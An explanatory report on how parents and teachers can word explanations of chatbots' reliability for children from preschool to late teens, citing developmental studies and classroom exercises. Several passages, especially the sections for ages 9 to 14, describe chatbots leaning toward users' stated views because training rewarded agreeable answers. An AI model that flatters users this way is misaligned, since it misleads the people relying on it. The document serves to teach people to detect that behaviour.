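Warnings can sometimes make people less likely to follow an AI system's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, gave adults a made-up medical task with advice from a biased AI system. Participants decided whether a patient was ill by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some participants heard that the system was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same, but those who heard about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and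 were less likely to repeat the system's bias later, when they worked without it. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made participants less likely to pick up the bias.

The warning only partly protected participants. In a third experiment, warned participants who worked with the AI system still made more errors than participants who worked alone.

The tasks may explain why the warnings had different effects. Anyone who looked carefully at a tissue sample could see which colour was more common, so a warned participant had an easy way to catch a mistake. Telling a real face from a generated one was much harder, and some participants never fully worked out the rule for the shapes. The timing and wording of warnings may matter too. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout the conversation reduced over-reliance.

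If that explanation is right, telling a child "Be careful, it can be wrong" will help when she can see for herself whether the answer is right, as with the coloured-grid puzzles, or can compare it with a page she has just read. It will help much less with a question about a distant moon, unless an adult has also shown her where to look up the answer.

A teacher can test a lesson on a small scale without a questionnaire about trust. Before the lesson, she gives pupils 20 chatbot answers, perhaps 14 right and 6 wrong, and lets them check the answers using books or the web. Each pupil marks the answers she would use in her homework. After the lesson, they repeat the exercise with 20 new answers of similar difficulty. A drop from accepting 5 of the 6 wrong answers to accepting 2 suggests that the lesson worked, unless pupils also go from accepting 13 of the 14 right answers to accepting 7. In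 that case, they have mostly learned to reject chatbot answers in general.

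## Explanations worded for each age, from preschool to the late teens

An explanation can change which answers a child accepts only if the child understands the words in it. Many six-year-olds don't yet understand "probably" and "guessing" as adults do, so they may misunderstand a sentence that sounds simple to an adult, such as "It's probably right, but sometimes it's guessing."

### When children understand "know", "think" and "guess"

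Psychologists test whether children understand these words by hiding a sticker in a box. *Conversational correlates of children's acquisition of mental verbs* (Howard, Mayeux and Naigles, 2008) describes a version in which a cow puppet says "I think it's in the blue box" and a cat puppet says "I know it's in the yellow box." A child who understands that "know" expresses more certainty than "think" should choose the yellow box. When Chris Moore and colleagues ran the original experiment in 1989, 3-year-olds chose at random and 4-year-olds did better than chance. Children didn't reliably treat "think" as more certain than "guess" until they were 8. An adult talking to a six-year-old should therefore contrast "guess" with "know" rather than with "think."

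Adults make "think" harder to learn by using it when they have no doubt, as in "I think it's time for your nap." Howard and colleagues studied 60 children aged 3 and 4 and recorded how their mothers used verbs like "think." Children whose mothers asked more questions with these verbs did better on the tests, and those whose mothers made more statements with them did worse. This is only a correlation, but "Do you know, or are you guessing?" is an easy question to add to a conversation.

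*On the role of language in children's early understanding of others* (Matsui, Yamamoto and McCagg, 2006) compared how children aged 3 to 6 use a speaker's certainty and the quality of her evidence, both of which Japanese marks with short sentence endings. The children could use the speaker's certainty before they could use the quality of her evidence. This order is unhelpful with chatbots, whose answers usually sound certain and often show no evidence.

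### When "probably" means probably

Three-year-olds have trouble keeping two possibilities in mind. In *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2022) hid one coin in a single chest and another in one of a pair of chests. Only the single chest was certain to hold a coin, but 3-year-olds picked it just 62% of the time. In another version, the children first threw one chest away, usually one of the pair. They then chose at random between the single chest and the remaining chest of the pair, as if both were certain to hold a coin. Leahy and colleagues conclude that the children imagined one possible hiding place and treated it as fact.

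"It might be wrong" may therefore mean little to a 3-year-old. But the youngest children in Armstrong's study of 3- to 7-year-olds could already tell "might" from "will" more often than they would by chance. Choosing between two words may be easier than planning for two outcomes.

Children take several more years to understand words for chance. In *Developmental Trajectories in the Understanding of Everyday Uncertainty Terms*, Meder, Mayrhofer and Ruggeri had 160 children aged 4 to 14 visit imaginary planets on a tablet. A robot told them, for example, that the monsters on a planet "often" have paws, and the children moved an unnumbered slider to a point between "none" and "all". Up to about age 7, many children pushed the slider to one end, although only 15 did so for every word. From about age 9, the average answers were close to those of adults. In *Children's understanding of adverbs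 denoting degree of likelihood*, Hoffner, Cantor and Badzinski (1990) had similarly found that preschoolers understood very little of "possibly", "probably" and "definitely", while most fourth graders (aged 9 or 10) could tell all three apart.

A six-year-old who hears that a chatbot is "usually right" may think it is always right. "Rarely wrong" carries the same risk, because children often say that improbable events can't happen. However, *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* gives reasons to doubt that they mean this literally.

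Children understand proportions before they understand words like "usually". According to studies cited in *The Development of Spatial–Temporal, Probability, and Covariation Information*, their judgements of chance follow sensible ratios from kindergarten age. An adult can therefore use nine green counters and one red one to show a six-year-old what "usually" means.

Numbers are still useful in adolescence. In *Adolescents' misinterpretation of health risk probability expressions*, some of the 150 adolescents thought "probably" and "possibly" meant the same thing or swapped their meanings. The group agreed more closely on what "30% chance" meant.

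### When children can reason about motives and training

*Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that from about age 5, children start to mistrust people whose interests oppose their own, such as opponents in a game. They take much longer to see that someone can be biased without meaning to be. In *The Development of Cynicism*, Mills and Keil (2005) asked children why a character had made a false claim that served the character's own interests. According to a summary in The Psychologist, even six-year-olds tended to call such a claim a lie, but only 12-year-olds often attributed it to unintended bias.

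How early an adult can explain why chatbots agree with people depends on whether the child can tell a bias from a lie. Training that rewards agreeable answers works more like a bias, but a seven-year-old who hears "People trained it to say what you like" may well decide that the chatbot is a liar and stop believing its correct answers.

### Three questions at five ages

Each table below answers the same three questions: "How does it know?", "Why was it wrong?" and "Should I believe it?" In the last column, "supported" means an experiment with children of that age supports the main idea, "inferred" means the evidence comes from another age, and "reasoned only" means there is no such experiment. Nobody has tested the exact sentences in the tables.

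The ages are approximate. Dangol and colleagues note that older children don't always understand how AI works any better, so a 13-year-old who is new to the subject can start with a younger child's version. After any of these explanations, it is better to check understanding by asking for a prediction, such as what the chatbot will do if someone asks about a book that doesn't exist, than by asking "Do you understand?" *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) cites a review which found that young children often say they have understood when they haven't.

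### Ages 3 to 5

| Question | What an adult could say | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How does it know? | "It's a computer. It practised with lots and lots of writing." | Reasoned only |
| Why was it wrong? | "It made a mistake. Look, there are four bears." | Supported from age 4 |
| Should I believe it? | "Let's look together." | Reasoned only |

The answer about the bears describes a mistake that has already happened, so the child doesn't have to imagine two possibilities. By age 4, children can use mistakes like this when deciding whom to believe.

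To try it, an adult photographs a heap of toy bears, asks a chatbot how many there are and reads out the answer. The adult and child then count the bears together. The child doesn't need to use the chatbot herself. They should repeat this with several heaps, and the adult should say "It got that one right" as readily as "It made a mistake."

"Practised" covers both stages of training but leaves out what the practice was. It also makes the machine sound a little like a child at school, so a four-year-old may conclude that a mistake was naughty or that the chatbot will be sad about it. The adult can answer, "It wasn't being naughty. We count so that we know."

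### Ages 6 to 8

| Question | What an adult could say | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How does it know? | "It practised working out which word comes next, and people helped it practise giving good answers. Now it makes its answer bit by bit." | Reasoned only |
| Why was it wrong? | "Sometimes it doesn't know, and it guesses. A guess can sound just as sure." | Inferred from ages 4 and 5 |
| Should I believe it? | "Lots of its answers are right and some are wrong. Let's check the ones that matter." | Supported up to age 7 |

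The sentence about guessing is based on the experiment with the confident woman who was wrong about whales, and the advice to check is based on the zorpie experiments. A six-year-old may hear "sometimes" as "always", so the adult should put the nine green counters and the red one on the table while saying it.

A game with two cups can show a child that sounding sure doesn't make someone right. The adult covers her eyes while someone else puts a sticker under one cup. She peeks in some rounds but not others, and always names a cup in the same confident voice, as in "It's under the blue cup." The child soon has a reason to ask, "Did you look?" The adult's guesses will be right about half the time, so the child also sees that a guess can be right.

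The game can mislead her if she then asks the chatbot "Did you look?" and believes the reply. To check a chatbot's answer, she has to open a book or ask someone who knows, which is like lifting the cup in the game. This version leaves out web search, the list of possible next words, and which answers are most likely to be guesses.

### Ages 9 to 11

| Question | What an adult could say | Basis |
|---|---|---|
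| How does it know? | "At each step it has lots of possible next words, some likelier than others. Its practice set those chances, and it got points for good answers. Sometimes it also uses pages it has just found on the web." | Reasoned only |
| Why was it wrong? | "If hardly anyone has written about something, it had little to practise on. And in many tests a guess could win a point, but 'I don't know' couldn't." | Reasoned only |
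| Should I believe it? | "Would lots of people have written about this? If so, it's probably right. If not, look it up." | Inferred from ages 13 to 15 |

The explanation can now use "likelier" and "probably", since Meder and colleagues found close agreement between children and adults from about this age. The advice on what to believe gives the child a particular sign to look for, which is an obscure subject. Having a particular sign also seems to have helped the French pupils aged 13 to 15, although theirs was a missing detail in a prompt.

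The breakfast game with the ten-sided die suits this age, and there was little like it before. Swift found that an earlier activity had pupils count pairs of words but not use the counts to write anything. A likely misunderstanding is that a random draw gives every word an equal chance, because many children connect randomness with fairness by about ten, according to *Children's understanding of probability*, a review published by the Nuffield Foundation. A child can see that the chances aren't equal when honey has five numbers on the die and toast has one.

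To check a chatbot's reliability, a class writes ten questions and sorts them into "lots of people have written about this" and "hardly anyone has". The capital of France goes in the first pile and the name of the school's caretaker in 1987 in the second. The pupils predict which answers will be right, ask the chatbot and look up the facts. The teacher should also discuss what counts as a good reason for a prediction. In *When children can explain why they believe a claim*, prompting children to explain their beliefs had no clear effect, but children who gave more plausible reasons suggested better tests of the claim.

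Even on a famous subject, a language model may get obscure details wrong. Millions of pages mention Mars, but few give the depth of one small crater. Before trusting such a detail, a pupil can ask, "Would lots of people have written down *this number*?"

A warning alone doesn't replace this practice. Jacobs and colleagues showed 23 German children aged 9 to 13 a video explaining that an AI programming tutor could be wrong. The children then worked with the tutor for about 45 minutes, and 17% of its responses contained a central factual error. Nine children still trusted its answers to always be correct, and only seven reported noticing mistakes. Every child saw the video, so the study can't show whether it helped a little.

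This version also leaves out why a chatbot agrees with people. Until children can understand unintended bias, an adult can teach the habit without the reason: "Ask it before you tell it what you think."

### Ages 12 to 14

| Question | What an adult could say | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How does it know? | "All that practice is called training, and it changed billions of numbers inside the model. It answers with those numbers and any pages it has just found. Chatting doesn't normally change them." | Reasoned only |
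| Why was it wrong? | "Its training also rewarded answers people liked, and people like being agreed with. So it can lean your way without lying." | Supported at 12, with stories about people |
| Should I believe it? | "Ask without giving your own answer. See what's missing, ask about that, and check anything your work depends on." | Partly supported at 13 to 15 |

The French workshop supports the advice to ask about what is missing, but the advice to check facts is reasoned only.

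Pupils can measure how often a chatbot changes its answer to agree with them. They choose six facts they can look up and ask about each one in three new conversations. In the first they ask a neutral question, in the second they add a wrong answer ("I think it's 1912, isn't it?"), and in the third they add the right one. They then count how often the chatbot's answer changed. Without the third conversation, a pupil could decide that a chatbot's agreement always means she has made a mistake. "It agreed with two of my six wrong answers" is also more useful to a 13-year-old than "It sometimes agrees too much", because adolescents interpret words like "sometimes" loosely.

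Some pupils will conclude that the company is tricking them and that they should believe nothing. Others may trust the chatbot too much when it contradicts them. Older children who heard Mills and Keil's stories were more willing to accept a statement that went against the speaker's own interests. By similar reasoning, if a chatbot tends to agree with people, its disagreement is slightly better evidence than its agreement. But it can still be wrong when it disagrees, so the pupil has to look the fact up.

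This version doesn't explain how training changes the numbers, or that developers also try to make their models less agreeable.

### Ages 15 to 18

| Question | What an adult could say | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How does it know? | "Pre-training fitted its numbers to a huge amount of text. Post-training then made high-scoring answers more likely. The company chose the text and the scoring." | Inferred from university students |
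| Why was it wrong? | "Look for the cause. Was it a fact few people recorded, a guess, agreement with you, or a page it misread?" | Reasoned only |
| Should I believe it? | "How often is it right on questions like this, and what would a mistake cost you?" | Reasoned only |

At this age pupils can train a small language model themselves. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) presents a tool for doing this in a web browser on an ordinary laptop. The user chooses some training text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and within minutes the model's output changes from random characters to something more like sentences.

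Pope and Tedre asked 162 first-year university students in Finland why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text, before and after they used one for homework. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated its results from English, fell from 37 to 10. The study had no comparison group and did not measure which answers students accepted.

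The exercise can also create a new misconception. Many students wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short, which explains a tiny model's mistakes well. But a 17-year-old could infer from this that a big enough model would make no mistakes. The teacher can respond with the example of Adam Kalai's birthday.

A pupil can find out how often a chatbot is right by testing it on 20 well-known facts and 20 obscure ones from a subject she is studying. Suppose it gets 19 of the first group right and 12 of the second. Its overall score of 31 out of 40, or 78%, is too low for the well-known facts and too high for the obscure ones. For the next obscure fact, 60% is a better estimate, but it is rough because with only 20 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

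Whether the estimate is high enough depends on the stakes. She might accept a 60% chance that the answer is right for a pub quiz but not for the dose of a medicine. The wording is limited to one kind of question at a time to avoid the general doubt that the Estonian lesson seems to have caused. It leaves out most of the mathematics and the research on what happens inside a model.

### Joining the versions with "and"

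To check that a younger child's explanation stays true as later ones add detail, an adult can join it to the next one with "and": "It practised with lots of writing, *and* the practice was working out which word comes next, *and* that set the chances for each word, *and* the chances come from billions of numbers." If the adult has to say "actually" instead, the earlier explanation fails the check.

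One popular explanation fails this test. Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI isn't just robots*, an article for parents and teachers, suggests telling children that Alexa can make them laugh, "but a human created that joke." That was fair when voice assistants mostly repeated stored jokes. But a six-year-old who believes it about a chatbot will expect every joke to have a human author. When she asks for one about her own hamster, the adult will have to explain that the chatbot made it up.

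To explain a language model's jokes to a six-year-old, an adult can say, "People wrote lots of jokes, and it practised with them." This credits the people who wrote the jokes. At nine, the child can add "and it can put the pieces together in new ways" without having to unlearn the earlier explanation.

### What parents and teachers are told

The most common published advice is for parents and children to explore a chatbot together. In UNICEF's *Parenting in the AI age*, Ying Xu, who studies AI and learning at Harvard, suggests typing a child's question into a chatbot and discussing which parts of the answer seem helpful or not quite right. Researchers at the Australian National University also recommend chatting with AI together. WBHM's *Why parents need to talk to their teens about AI* advises parents to try the tools themselves first and to start the conversation in elementary school.

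The suggested wording varies. Xu would tell young children that AI tools "do not 'think' or 'feel' the way people do". The phrase "the way people do" makes the sentence easy to build on, because a teenager can later ask what the differences are. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's article says flatly that a device doesn't know anything, which is harder to extend. But Xu also suggests saying that the tools follow instructions, which could lead a child to think that somebody wrote out every step.

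Age bands in this advice are often wide. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots and Your Child* (2026) recommends no chatbots up to age 5, limited use beside an adult from 6 to 12, and supervised use for homework and creative work from 13. These bands are sensible for deciding who may use a chatbot but too wide for choosing words, since "probably" means something different to most six-year-olds and most 12-year-olds. Today's Parent treats ages 7 to 13 as one stage, in which it advises parents to help children separate confidence from evidence. Parents could start with the two-cup game at 7 and move on to counting how often a chatbot gives in to a wrong answer by 13.

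Much of the advice focuses only on chatbots' errors. PolitiFact suggests asking whether a chatbot has ever told the child something false, and Common Sense Media suggests asking where the child disagreed with it. A parent sheet for an elementary school lesson, Alameda County's *Understanding AI Through Language*, suggests asking, "Should we always trust something just because it sounds confident?" Most children will guess that the adult wants to hear "no". A parent could balance these questions by also asking, "Which answer did you check and find was right?"

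The Raspberry Pi Foundation, UNICEF, Common Sense Media and Alameda County cite no experiment showing that their wording changes which answers children accept. Common Sense Media cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies, but on how pupils' use of AI affects their learning, not on how adults explain AI. The ANU researchers say research is struggling to keep up with children's use of AI. Their interviews with 9- to 12-year-olds are about friendship and wellbeing, so are unlikely to show which explanations work.
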